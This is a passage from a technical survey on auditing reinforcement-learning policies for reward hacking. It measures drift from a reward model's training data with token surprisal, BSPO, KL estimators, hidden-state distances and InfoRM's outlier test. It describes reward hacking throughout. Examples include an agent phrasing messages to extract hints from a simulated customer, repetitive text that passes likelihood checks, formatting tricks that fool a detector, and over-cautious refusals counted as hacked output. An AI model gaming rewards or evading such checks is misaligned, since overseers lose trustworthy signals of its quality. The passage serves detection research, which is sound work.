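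Questions to a user are just as ambiguous. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to play the customer in training, and warn that an agent could learn to phrase its messages to get extra hints from the simulated customer. When the simulator was set to respond predictably, the agents earned higher training rewards but did worse on a separate benchmark. An audit with a single "ask the user" label would count an honest request for a missing date and an attempt to extract a hint as the same action. More specific labels help only if the auditor already suspects what to look for.

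### New patterns that work better

Some unseen transitions are improvements. The NetHack agent's average deepest level rose from 1.5 to 4.8 as its actions shifted towards skills. In the X-ray experiment, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 65.2% with memory.

*SearchArt* reports a case that is harder to judge. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are difficult to find, the median number of turns was 20 both before and after training, but the 90th percentile rose from 81 to 99. The Huawei team interprets this as useful persistence on hard questions. The agent's score also rose from 61.0 to 70.1, though the earlier score comes from an official report and the later one from the team's own test, and the extra turns may not have caused the gain. In a transition matrix, productive persistence and a search loop can both appear as more searches following searches. Labeling searches that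 return new information separately from those that repeat earlier results would help distinguish the two.

Gaps in the training traces can also make sensible behaviour look unusual. Zeng and colleagues argue that datasets built from successful tool sequences contain too few cases in which the system rejects an action and the agent has to recover. A policy that recovers well from a rejected payment would then produce many transitions that are missing from the traces. Keren and colleagues argue that people who write agent tasks from a written scenario cover only a narrow subset of the possible tool sequences. By starting from the tool sequences instead, Keren and colleagues more than doubled the number of distinct tool combinations in a set of tasks.

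The preference labels in the reward model's training data can help an auditor interpret a shift. Keren and colleagues' model of tool sequences keeps separate counts for sequences that a language model judged plausible and implausible. An auditor could similarly count transitions separately in preferred and rejected traces. Suppose repeated searching occurs 300 times in rejected traces and almost never in preferred ones. A policy that searches repeatedly is still within the recorded transitions, and the reward model's training data includes evidence against the habit. A high score for such traces would therefore suggest an error inside the support.

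## Likelihood under a model cloned from the training traces

Action patterns depend on a vocabulary that the auditor chooses. A language model can learn what is usual in the reward model's training data from the text itself. The auditor fits a next-token model to the recorded responses by behaviour cloning, then computes the probability this model assigns to each token the policy writes. A very low probability suggests that the recorded responses seldom continued that way after a similar prefix.

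The cloned model, μ̂, estimates the source distribution μ. It normally starts from a pretrained language model, because preference data contain too little text to learn a language from. The clone should learn from both preferred and rejected responses, because the reward model did. The auditor also needs to hold out some prompts with all their responses, because a clone can partly memorise its training responses, which would make new text from the same source look unusual by comparison.

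### Surprisal of tokens and responses

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability:

s_t = −log μ̂(y_t | x, y_{<t})

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.0001 has 9.2. For a response of T tokens, an auditor can compute:

- mean surprisal: (1/T) · Σ_t s_t
- worst-token surprisal: max_t s_t
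- low-probability count: the number of tokens with μ̂(y_t | x, y_{<t}) < ε

The table applies these measures to three invented responses of 1,000 tokens each, with ε = 0.0001.

| Response | Mean surprisal | Worst token | Tokens below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 9.5 | 1 |
| The same, but with 20 garbled tokens at 12 nats each | 1.22 | 12 | 21 |
| Unfamiliar style throughout | 2.00 | 9.0 | 0 |

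The garbled passage barely changes the mean, and the unfamiliar style doesn't show up in the count or the worst token. The highest mean over any 20 consecutive tokens is a useful addition because it detects a strange passage without changing much for a single rare name.

Ordinary text contains improbable tokens. Suppose a story is about to name a character, and each of 1,000 single-token surnames has a probability of 0.00005. Together they have a probability of 5%, so one story in 20 from the original source will use one of them and fall below the threshold.

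This makes any rule that rejects a response for a single improbable token depend heavily on length. If a share q of ordinary tokens fall below the threshold independently, the chance that an ordinary response contains at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^T

For q = 0.1%, this is 10% at 100 tokens, 63% at 1,000 and 95% at 3,000. If a policy's answers grew from 100 to 1,000 tokens and nothing else about them changed, most of its responses would appear to have left the support.

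Counting the improbable tokens works better. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary 1,000-token response has one improbable token on average, and only 0.4% of such responses have five or more. At 3,000 tokens, the cut-off has to rise from five to nine to keep the false-alarm rate that low. Real tokens are not independent, since one rare name may span several tokens, so the auditor should set the cut-off using held-out responses of similar length. The cut-off for worst-token surprisal should be set the same way, because the maximum tends to rise with the number of tokens.

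### Behaviour-supported policy optimisation

Dai and colleagues built a per-token test into training itself, in a method called behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO). Their reward model, ScoreLM, has two output layers on one network. One gives the score, and the other is the original next-token layer, which developers usually remove when they turn a language model into a reward model. The loss adds a cloning term to the usual preference loss:

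Loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) − α · log μ̂(y_t | x, y_{<t})

The preference term is averaged over pairs and the cloning term over tokens, and α was 0.01 in the experiments. ScoreLM was about as accurate as ordinary reward models at all three sizes tested, and training it took little more memory or computation than standard training.

In the theory, a token is supported after a given prefix if μ̂ gives it a probability above zero, and a response is supported if all its tokens are. Because a softmax never outputs zero, the practical algorithm uses a threshold of 10⁻⁴. Among the powers of ten that Dai and colleagues tried, thresholds from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ worked, while 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ gave slower improvement, perhaps because the higher value excluded ordinary tokens and the lower one admitted unfamiliar ones.

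BSPO acts on value estimates, which reinforcement learning uses to decide which tokens to encourage. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that the policy can expect after adding token a to prefix s. The standard Bellman operator, written 𝒯, updates this estimate from the values one step later:

𝒯Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E_{a′∼π}[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the prefix with a added, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. BSPO keeps this update for supported tokens and gives all others the lowest possible value:

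𝒯_μ̂ Q(s, a) = 𝒯Q(s, a) if μ̂(a | s) > 0, and Q_min otherwise

where Q_min = r_min / (1 − γ) and r_min is the lowest reward for any single step. In practice the algorithm estimates a value for each prefix instead of each token, uses a fixed floor of −15, and updates the policy with PPO.

Suppose that after some prefix, the policy picks supported tokens 90% of the time, with an average value of 4. The other 10% of the time, it picks an unsupported token that the reward model overrates at 8. The prefix is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.4, so the unsupported token's value is above average and training makes the token more likely. If the floor of −15 replaces the 8, the prefix is worth 2.1, the unsupported token's value is far below average, and training makes the token less likely. The earlier tokens that led to this prefix also lose some value.

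Dai and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge, and that the floor doesn't change the values of supported tokens once the policy writes only those tokens. A KL penalty, by contrast, also lowers the return from familiar responses if the initial policy rarely wrote them. They also prove that idealised BSPO keeps improving the policy until it reaches the highest reward-model score possible using only supported tokens. Whether that score is right on supported text is an empirical question.

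### How well the supported label predicted errors

Dai and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model, which they trained from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 57,000 preference pairs. They then used it to relabel 30,000 pairs for proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model.

They collected the responses the policy wrote during ordinary PPO training and paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt. The proxy was correct on a pair if it and the gold model both scored the same response higher.

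| Training run | Accuracy on supported responses | Accuracy on unsupported responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

The paper's main text reports the first run, which has the widest gap. The averages over all three runs are 74.1% and 59.8%. Accuracy on supported responses was close to the proxy's accuracy on its test set.

The gap is good evidence that the label is informative, but it does not show that support is the cause. Unsupported responses became more common later in training, when the policy had also had longer to find the proxy's errors. PPO's responses also grew towards the length limit, and longer responses are more likely to contain an improbable token. Comparing supported and unsupported responses of equal length from the same training step would control for both.

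The training results are useful evidence because BSPO directly changed the number of unsupported tokens. That number rose sharply with ordinary methods as over-optimisation set in, but stayed low with BSPO. BSPO's gold reward kept rising at all three proxy sizes and ended above that of every baseline, including PPO with and without a KL penalty and two methods that combined four reward models. BSPO also produced shorter responses than plain PPO, so some of its advantage may come from length.

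In a separate test, GPT-4o replaced the gold model as judge. PPO's win rate against the initial model fell from 50.8% after 79 steps to 46.8% after 158, while BSPO's rose from 57.5% to 61.5%. Neither test used human judges. Dai and colleagues also point out that BSPO may not help on unfamiliar prompts, because there may be no supported response to them.

### Three distances that share the name KL

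Training logs and papers use "KL" for several different quantities, and two of the common ones do not involve the reward training data.

| Distance | What it compares | What a rise indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler–trainer gap | The same policy in the software that generates text and in the software that updates the weights | A numerical mismatch |
| Drift from the initial policy | π and π₀ | Training has changed the policy |
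| Drift from the reward training data | π and μ | The policy favours responses that are rare in the source |

Only drift from the reward training data answers the audit's question.

The sampler–trainer gap exists because the two programs round differently, so the same weights give slightly different token probabilities. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average difference was small but that some tokens differed by nearly 1 nat, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. These differences can severely harm training. In one run with a 30-billion-parameter model, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, whereas an otherwise identical run with exactly matching probabilities reached 0.753. The gap is therefore worth monitoring, but it doesn't measure whether the text resembles a reward model's training data.

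*End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (Zhang, 2026) shows how easily two different quantities can end up with the name "KL". The training software logged the sampler–trainer gap as "kl", and the same runs included a separate KL penalty for drift from the initial policy. Changing the sampler's number format to match the trainer's cut the logged KL by 16%, even though the weights were held fixed and the policy had not changed.

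The usual KL penalty measures drift from the initial policy, and Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the same quantity. It can differ greatly from drift from the reward model's training data, which is what an auditor needs to measure. Suppose that 1% of the responses in the training data have headings, that the initial policy used headings in 90% of its answers, and that the current policy uses them in 95%. If nothing else differs, drift from the initial policy is 0.02 nats and drift from the data is 4.2 nats. Now suppose instead that 95% of the training responses have headings and that training has raised the policy's rate from 10% to 95%. Drift from the initial policy is then 2.0 nats, and drift from the data is zero.

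In experiments, BSPO avoided over-optimisation at larger distances from the initial policy than PPO with a KL penalty could, whatever the strength of the penalty. A policy can evidently move far from its starting point and still write text that the reward model scores accurately.

### Estimating KL from samples

No one can compute the KL divergence between two language models exactly, because that would mean summing over every possible response. Instead, the auditor samples responses from the policy and computes the log density ratio for each:

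ℓ = log π(y | x) − log μ̂(y | x)

The average of ℓ is an unbiased estimate of KL(π ‖ μ̂), but single values can be negative and vary widely. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) describes an alternative that averages ℓ²/2, which has low variance but is biased. It also describes an unbiased estimator, k3, which adds to ℓ a term whose expected value is zero. The table gives the value that each estimator approaches for policies A and B from the coverage discussion. Policy A includes a worked example in every answer, while the source includes one in 10% of answers. Policy B imitates the source except for one odd response, which it writes 1% of the time.

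| Estimator | Average of | Policy A (true KL 2.30) | Policy B (true KL 0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | ℓ | 2.30 | 0.09 |
| k2 | ℓ²/2 | 2.65 | 0.49 |
| k3 | e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ | 1.40 | 0.09 |

For policy B, k2 is more than five times too high. For policy A, k3 is too low because e^(−ℓ) averages 1 only if the policy sometimes writes everything the source can write, and policy A never leaves out the worked example. A real policy would leave it out very occasionally, and those rare outputs would bring the average back up, but a sample of ordinary size would probably contain none of them.

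Even k1 can fail on policy B. If the sample doesn't include the odd response, the estimated KL is −0.01, but KL divergence can't be negative.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, reduce the variance by using the full next-token distributions. For each prefix in a sampled response, they compute the exact KL divergence between the two models' distributions over the next token, then add up the results:

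KL estimate = average over samples of Σ_t KL(π(· | x, y_{<t}) ‖ μ̂(· | x, y_{<t}))

This is a Rao-Blackwellised estimator, meaning it replaces a random quantity with its exact average given part of the sample. It is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is never higher than k1's. The two models must share a vocabulary, but the extra computation is small compared with generating the text.

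The method suits audits because it can detect rare behaviors that appear in no sampled response. If policy B's odd response opens with a token that the source almost never uses first, the difference appears in the first-position distribution, which is part of every sample. The method can still miss a behavior that begins only after an unusual prefix.

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on a small model, GPT-2, before and after training it to write positive film reviews. They drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts.

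| Estimator | Average estimate | Standard deviation, one sample per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| k3 | 6.28 | 2.54 |
| Rao-Blackwellised | 6.76 | 0.11 |

Amini and colleagues attribute k3's bias to numerical instability. The estimator's high variance came from samples such as negative reviews, which the original model wrote often and the trained model wrote rarely. k3 works well when the two models are close, as consecutive versions of a policy are, but a policy at the end of training may not be close to a model cloned from the reward model's training data.

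The samples must also come from the audited policy. According to the documentation for TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, k3 estimates neither direction of the KL divergence when the tokens come from another source. An auditor therefore can't use k3 on the recorded training responses or on responses from an earlier version of the policy. Amini and colleagues show how to reuse old responses, weighting each by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one, but these weights become extreme for long responses.

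Sampling settings matter for the same reason. Dai and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The π in the formula has to be computed at the sampling temperature, or it will describe a different distribution from the one that produced the text.

More samples reduce the sampling error but not the error in the clone:

E_π[ℓ] = KL(π ‖ μ) + E_π[log μ(y | x) − log μ̂(y | x)]

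The last term is the clone's error on the policy's responses, and it can be positive or negative. Low surprisal on held-out training responses is weak evidence about this error, because the policy may write text unlike the clone's training data. One check is to fit two clones from different pretrained models. If their estimates differ by 20 nats per response, a rise of 5 nats during training is hard to interpret.

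### When unfamiliar text has a high likelihood

Surprisal alone, without the policy's own probabilities, is not a measure of distance. Its average over the policy's responses has two parts:

E_π[−log μ̂(y | x)] = H(π) + KL(π ‖ μ̂)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how much its answers to a prompt vary. Reinforcement learning often lowers it. If the entropy falls from 100 to 60 nats per response while the KL divergence rises from 6 to 30, the average surprisal falls from 106 to 90. An auditor who tracked only surprisal would conclude that the policy had moved closer to the data, although its KL divergence from the clone had risen fivefold.

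Repetitive text is the extreme case. Suppose a policy writes a 20-token sentence and repeats it until the response reaches 1,000 tokens. Language models readily continue a repeated pattern, so after a few repetitions the clone may give every further token a probability above 0.99. If the opening sentence has a total surprisal of 20 nats, the start of the repetition adds 10, and the rest adds another 10, the mean is 0.04 nats per token, compared with about 1 for an ordinary response. If the 10 nats at the start of the repetition are spread over several tokens, no token's probability falls below 0.0001, and BSPO's test would pass the whole response.

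The same mathematics applies to a biased coin. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. But that sequence turns up less than once in 30,000 attempts, and a typical sequence has about ten tails. The outcomes with the highest likelihood can therefore be quite unlike the typical ones.

The best-known demonstration is *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), which Dai and colleagues cite. In it, Nalisnick and colleagues found that image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs of the kind they were trained on.

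One option is to test for typicality, flagging responses with unusually low surprisal as well as those with unusually high surprisal. The repetitive response, at 0.04 nats per token, would stand out from held-out responses, at about 1. The test can miss a response whose abnormalities cancel out. If half of a response is repetition and the other half is garbled text at 2 nats per token, its mean surprisal would be about 1.

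The log density ratio ℓ is a better guide to what the policy has learned. If the policy now produces the repetitive response readily, its total surprisal might be 4 nats against the clone's 40. Then ℓ is 36 and the density ratio is e^36, or about 4 × 10^15, even though the clone gives every token a fairly high probability. For an ordinary response, the totals might be 994 and 1,000 nats, a log ratio of only 6. Dividing by length can make this difference hard to see in long responses, because 36 nats over 1,000 tokens is only 0.036 nats per token.

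Another reply is to compare the clone with the pretrained model it started from. Cloning should have raised the probability of text that resembles the reward model's training data. Repetition is highly probable under both models, so being easy to predict does not raise its score in the comparison. This works only if cloning changed the model substantially. After light fine-tuning on a small dataset, the two models may differ so little that most of the comparison is noise, and a high likelihood under the clone may reflect the pretraining text more than the reward model's training data.

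## Distance in embeddings and in the reward model's hidden states

Likelihood under a cloned model depends on exact wording, so a paraphrase can look unusual even when the reward model treats it just like the original. An auditor can instead turn each response into a vector and measure distances between vectors. The vectors may come from an embedding model, a general-purpose network that places texts with similar meanings close together. They may also be the reward model's own hidden states, the vectors h(x, y) that its linear scoring layer turns into scores:

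r(x, y) = a · h(x, y) + b

The reward model's score depends on the text only through the hidden state h. If a new response has nearly the same hidden state as thousands of training responses, the reward model gives it nearly the same score as them, even if a reader might notice differences. A general embedding has no such link to the score and may vary with differences in the text that don't affect the score.

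In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested whether the choice of features matters. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's hidden states on ordinary responses, and treated a large prediction error on a new response as a sign that the response was unfamiliar. For each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they drew 512 answers from a language model and picked the one with the best score after subtracting a penalty for the error. For comparison, they repeated the test with a small network trained to predict the outputs of a randomly initialised network.

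| How the answer was chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Reward score alone | 71.2% |
| Score minus a penalty based on random features | 74.9% |
| Score minus a penalty based on the reward model's hidden states | 81.0% |

The reward model's own features were clearly more useful here, although the test involved selecting among samples from a fixed model, with no reinforcement learning. The networks that reproduced the hidden states most closely were not better detectors. They ended at 78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for simpler networks. Yu and colleagues attribute this to powerful predictors also reproducing unfamiliar states.

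### Four measures of distance

Let h₁ … hₙ be the hidden states of n training responses and u₁ … uₘ the hidden states of m policy responses. The prompt also affects the hidden state, so the comparison is cleanest when the policy answers prompts from the reward model's training data.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a response lies from the mean h̄ of the training cloud, using the cloud's covariance matrix Σ:

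D(u) = √((u − h̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − h̄))

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much the training responses vary along it. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 5 and 0.2. A response 5 units from the mean on the first feature has a distance of 1, while a response 1 unit from the mean on the second has a distance of 5. Euclidean distance would rank them in the opposite order. D's weakness is that it treats the data as a single ellipsoid. If the training responses are all either long essays or one-line refusals, the mean falls between the two groups, and a response near the mean gets a small D even though it resembles no training response.

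The distance to the k-th nearest training example copes with separate groups:

d_k(u) = ‖u − h₍ₖ₎‖

Here h₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training state to u, with k set to 10, say, to guard against stray examples. The auditor can compare the distance from u to h₍ₖ₎ with the same distance for held-out training responses. In high dimensions, the distances to near and far responses may differ little. With 4,096 independent features of unit variance, two random responses are about 90 units apart, and the nearest of 10,000 is about 87 units away. Real hidden states vary mainly along far fewer directions, which eases the problem.

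A kernel two-sample distance compares the two sets as wholes. It needs a similarity function, such as K(a, b) = e^(−‖a − b‖² / 2s²), which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared maximum mean discrepancy, which Kumar and colleagues used to constrain a policy, is then

MMD² = mean K(h, h′) + mean K(u, u′) − 2 · mean K(h, u)

If the average similarity is 0.6 between training responses, 0.8 between policy responses and 0.5 across the sets, MMD² is 0.4. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. To find out how large a value chance would produce, the auditor shuffles the labels "training" and "policy" many times and recalculates MMD² each time, moving all the responses to a prompt together.

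This measure barely changes when a policy behaves unusually in only a few responses. If a share ε of the policy's responses is new and the rest match the data, MMD² is ε² times its value for the new responses alone, or one ten-thousandth of that value when ε is 1%. Policy B from the coverage discussion, which gives one odd response in a hundred, would therefore pass almost any kernel test with a practical sample size.

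The remaining method is to train a classifier to tell policy responses from training responses. If c(u) is the probability it gives to "policy", the density ratio is

w(u) = (n / m) · c(u) / (1 − c(u))

With equal numbers of training and policy responses, c = 0.9 means a ratio of 9. With 10,000 training responses and 1,000 policy responses, the same c means a ratio of 90. Unlike a direct calculation of the ratio, this estimate doesn't need the source model's probabilities. However, it gives the ratio for a hidden state, averaged over all the texts that share that state, so it can understate the ratio for a particular response.

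The estimate also breaks down when the sets are easy to separate. Once c is close to 1 everywhere, ratios of a thousand and a trillion are hard to tell apart. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SFT-to-RL*, met this problem when they trained a policy for image-based reasoning to fool such a classifier. They fine-tuned the policy on demonstrations first, because its responses were otherwise so easy to tell from the reference demonstrations that the classifier could quickly saturate and give the policy no useful signal.

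### InfoRM and its outlier test

The fullest attempt to detect reward hacking from distances of this kind is Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They changed the reward model so that distances in it would mean more. Their model, InfoRM, squeezes the hidden state into a noisy vector s of 128 or 256 numbers and computes the score from s alone. For each number, the network outputs a mean m and a standard deviation v, then draws s from that normal distribution. The training loss adds a charge for information:

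Loss = −log σ(r(s⁺) − r(s⁻)) + β · [KL(p(s | x, y⁺) ‖ N(0, I)) + KL(p(s | x, y⁻) ‖ N(0, I))]

where N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution that ignores the text. The charge for one number in s is ½(m² + v² − 1 − log v²). A number that carries no information has m = 0 and v = 1 and costs nothing. With m = 1 and v = 0.5 it costs 0.82, which adds 0.08 to the loss at β = 0.1, the value that worked best. For comparison, guessing between two responses gives a preference loss of 0.69. The network therefore has a reason to drop whatever doesn't help it predict the judges' choices, such as sheer length. This design is called an information bottleneck.

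Miao and colleagues used PPO to train policies from Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, then examined their responses to prompts from 15 datasets covering general instructions, safety and factual questions. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or went far off topic. In InfoRM's compressed space, the hacked responses lay far outside the cluster of responses from the initial fine-tuned model, before reinforcement learning, while normal responses stayed within it.

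The detection metric turns this into a count. If the cloud is normally distributed in d dimensions, squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, and each response gets a p-value:

pᵢ = P(χ²_d > Dᵢ²)

The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the share of responses with pᵢ below a chosen level such as 0.01. In 128 dimensions, a level of 0.01 flags responses with squared distances above about 168, compared with an average of 128 for the cloud itself. Real vectors are not exactly normal, so Miao and colleagues first remove extreme points from the cloud. An auditor can more safely set the cutoff at the 99th percentile of the distances for held-out reference responses.

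During training against a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first, then rose sharply as outliers appeared. With InfoRM as the reward model, it stayed much lower. In a comparison on Llama2-7B, only the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses. Euclidean distances overlapped heavily, and cosine distances (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) were close to zero for almost all responses.

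These results show that visibly bad responses are outliers, which is slightly different from showing that the method detects reward-model errors. GPT-4 labeled each response using only the prompt and the response, without the reward score, so it would count a repetitive answer as hacked even if the reward model had correctly scored it as bad, and it would miss a fluent answer that made a false claim and scored high. Miao and colleagues also present the separation mainly as plots, so it is hard to tell how many hacked responses a fixed threshold would miss.

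They then built the distance into the training objective:

maximise E[r(x, y) − γ · D(s)]

where γ = 0.1 worked best. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies against others, seeing each pair in both orders. For Llama2-7B, the policies trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty had these results, with ties making up the rest:

| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts, win–loss | Harmlessness prompts, win–loss |
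|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model, no penalty | 59.8%–10.9% | 65.8%–6.4% |
| InfoRM, no penalty | 28.2%–24.2% | 39.2%–16.3% |
| InfoRM with a KL penalty | 57.0%–13.0% | 30.0%–24.2% |

Most of the gain on helpfulness came from the bottleneck. The distance penalty mattered more on harmlessness, where some hacking remained with InfoRM alone. The advantage over the KL penalty was large for helpfulness but modest for harmlessness. GPT-4 both labeled the hacking and judged these comparisons, so the two kinds of evidence are not independent.

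Miao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the penalty. If the true reward is linear in the features and its weights lie in an ellipsoid around the fitted ones, the lowest score consistent with the data is the fitted score minus a multiple of the response's distance. Applying the penalty therefore amounts to scoring each response with the most pessimistic plausible reward model. The proof assumes that the preference pairs came from the fine-tuned model.

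### Which responses form the reference cloud

That assumption matters because h̄ and Σ in InfoRM's test come from the fine-tuned model's responses, not from the reward training data. The two differ in the experiments, where Miao and colleagues fine-tuned the policies on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, but trained the reward models on Anthropic's published preference data, whose responses came from other models.

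MOP therefore measures drift from the initial policy, as the usual KL penalty does, but in features related to preference. It starts near 1% by construction. Measured against the reward model's training data, the same run might start with 20% outliers and end with 22% (invented figures), which would mean that most of the mismatch existed before reinforcement learning began. An auditor can calculate the outlier rate against the training data by passing its recorded responses through the same encoder and recalculating the mean and covariance.

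Using the reward model's training data as the reference also changes which responses count as outliers. Preference data include rejected responses, some of which may be repetitive or evasive. A repetitive policy response could therefore be close to the training data, so the finding that hacked responses are outliers may not hold with this reference. Yu and colleagues made a similar substitution by training their predictor on policy samples as a proxy for the reward model's data.

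### Formatting marks, missing features and small samples

A classifier can learn to separate the policy's outputs from the preference data using any consistent difference between them. Suppose the software that exported the preference data added a blank line to every response. The classifier could then separate the two sets perfectly and produce very large density ratios, although the policy's text had not changed in any way that matters. Cleaning both sets with the same code removes the obvious artifacts. To check for others, the auditor can delete a suspected artifact and run the classifier and reward model again. If the classifier's output drops sharply and the reward score barely changes, the artifact was irrelevant to the reward model.

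Yu and colleagues' detector shows the same sensitivity in a less artificial setting. It demoted a long, wrong answer from first to 996th out of 1,000 and promoted a short, correct answer to another problem from 976th to first. They attribute both changes to the required final line, which the wrong answer lacked and the correct one had. Format and correctness coincided in these two cases, but a policy could easily learn to add the line to wrong answers.

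The opposite failure occurs when the hidden state leaves out the feature that matters. For example, if every dose in a set of medical preference data was correct, no label depended on the dose, and the reward model may map "take 50 mg" and "take 500 mg" to almost the same vector. If the policy then starts giving wrong doses in the usual style, all four distances stay near zero and the score stays high. A bottleneck makes this more likely, because its penalty on information encourages the network to discard anything the training pairs did not require. Repeating the measurement with a general embedding or an earlier layer of the reward model gives some protection.

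Hidden states can also move without changing the score, which depends on only one direction, a. The Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to directions in which the training data vary least, so a small shift along one of them can make up most of the distance even if it doesn't affect the score.

Estimating Σ takes many examples. With 1,000 training responses and a 4,096-dimensional hidden state, at least 3,097 directions have an estimated variance of zero, so the estimate of Σ cannot be inverted. Having somewhat more examples than dimensions is still not enough. The table assumes normally distributed data in 128 dimensions, no drift, and a threshold meant to flag 1% of responses.

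| Reference responses | Average squared distance of new responses | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 366 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 147 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 130 | 1.4% |

With 200 reference responses, an auditor would flag practically everything. Held-out responses reveal the inflation, because their distances are too large as well. Shrinkage, which mixes Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix, makes the estimate more stable:

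Σ_λ = (1 − λ)Σ + λ · (trace(Σ) / d) · I

Keeping only the directions of greatest variance also helps, but it discards the narrow directions in which a new response may be most unusual.

### Disagreements between tests on reward models

Researchers disagree about whether an ordinary reward model's hidden states are good enough for these tests. Dai and colleagues argued that existing detectors don't suit reward prediction because they need extra information about the unfamiliar inputs, so they used next-token likelihood instead. This objection is weaker in an audit, because the policy's responses are already available. When Miao and colleagues repeated their analysis in a standard reward model, the outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, and they concluded that MOP works only in InfoRM's compressed space.

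Yu and colleagues still got a useful signal from an ordinary reward model. Their predictor, trained only on GSM8K, helped on BigBench-Hard, whose tasks are difficult and mostly non-mathematical. Choosing among 512 answers by reward score alone was correct 1.7% of the time, compared with 22.1% for familiarity alone and 11.0% for the two combined. Since the domain was new to the predictor, its error probably reflected general regularities of well-formed answers as much as closeness to any training set.

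*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) also reports success with an ordinary reward model, Starling-RM-7B-alpha. A single layer added to the frozen model and trained on synthetic data accurately separated in-domain from out-of-domain text. Telling one domain from another is much easier than detecting that a policy has changed how it answers the same prompts, so this is weak evidence that the method would work in an audit.

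Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) pose the most direct challenge in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with DPO at three strengths of the coefficient β; higher values are meant to keep the policy closer to its starting model. They then trained each version on GSM8K problems, using the average score of three small reward models. Before this second stage, they measured the cosine distance between the policy's responses and the average hidden state of the reward training data.

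| β | Cosine distance | Reward-model disagreement | Hacking damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | between the other two | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The policy closest to the data suffered the most damage, and the three reward models disagreed most about its responses. This is thin evidence that a small distance is a warning sign, because three points fall into a given order by chance one time in six and all the models belong to one family. The damage figure adds up the periods when the reward score, divided by its starting value, exceeded the true accuracy divided by its own. For most of training the gap was negative, and in one run it swung to about −3 million, which suggests division by a starting value close to zero. Sahoo and colleagues also contradict their finding that the most damaged policy was nearest the data when they conclude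 that its responses were pushed out of the distribution.

Even so, the experiment shows a weakness of measuring distance to an average. The mean of many varied responses may lie where few of them do, so a policy whose outputs vary little can be close to the mean and still have few training examples nearby. Nearest-neighbour distances would help check for this. The experiment's distances also describe the policies before the second stage of training, so they don't show where each policy moved while it was exploiting the reward models.

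## Measuring drift in reward scores

The reward score is the single number that the reward model computes from its hidden state and that reinforcement learning maximises. Training software already logs this number for every response, so measuring its drift takes little extra work. Interpreting the drift is harder, because reward scores have no fixed zero and training is meant to raise them.

### Scores without a common zero

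Adding one constant to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, and the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. If C(x) is any function of the prompt, the loss stays the same when every score becomes

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

because both responses in a pair gain the same amount. A well-fitted reward model may therefore give 5 to a mediocre answer to one prompt and −1 to an excellent answer to another. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as judgements of factual accuracy, don't have this problem.

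To remove C(x), the auditor can subtract the score of a reference response y₀ to the same prompt:

c(x, y) = r(x, y) − r(x, y₀)

This centred score has a meaning, because σ(c) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a judge would prefer y to y₀.

Subtracting the score of a single reference response adds that response's random variation to the result. If the scores of responses to a prompt have variance s², subtracting the average score of k independent references gives centred scores a variance of s²(1 + 1/k), so one reference doubles the variance and eight increase it by an eighth. For a fair comparison, the recorded responses and the current policy's responses also need the same references. The auditor can have the initial policy write eight responses to each prompt in the reward training data, then subtract their average score from the scores of both sets.

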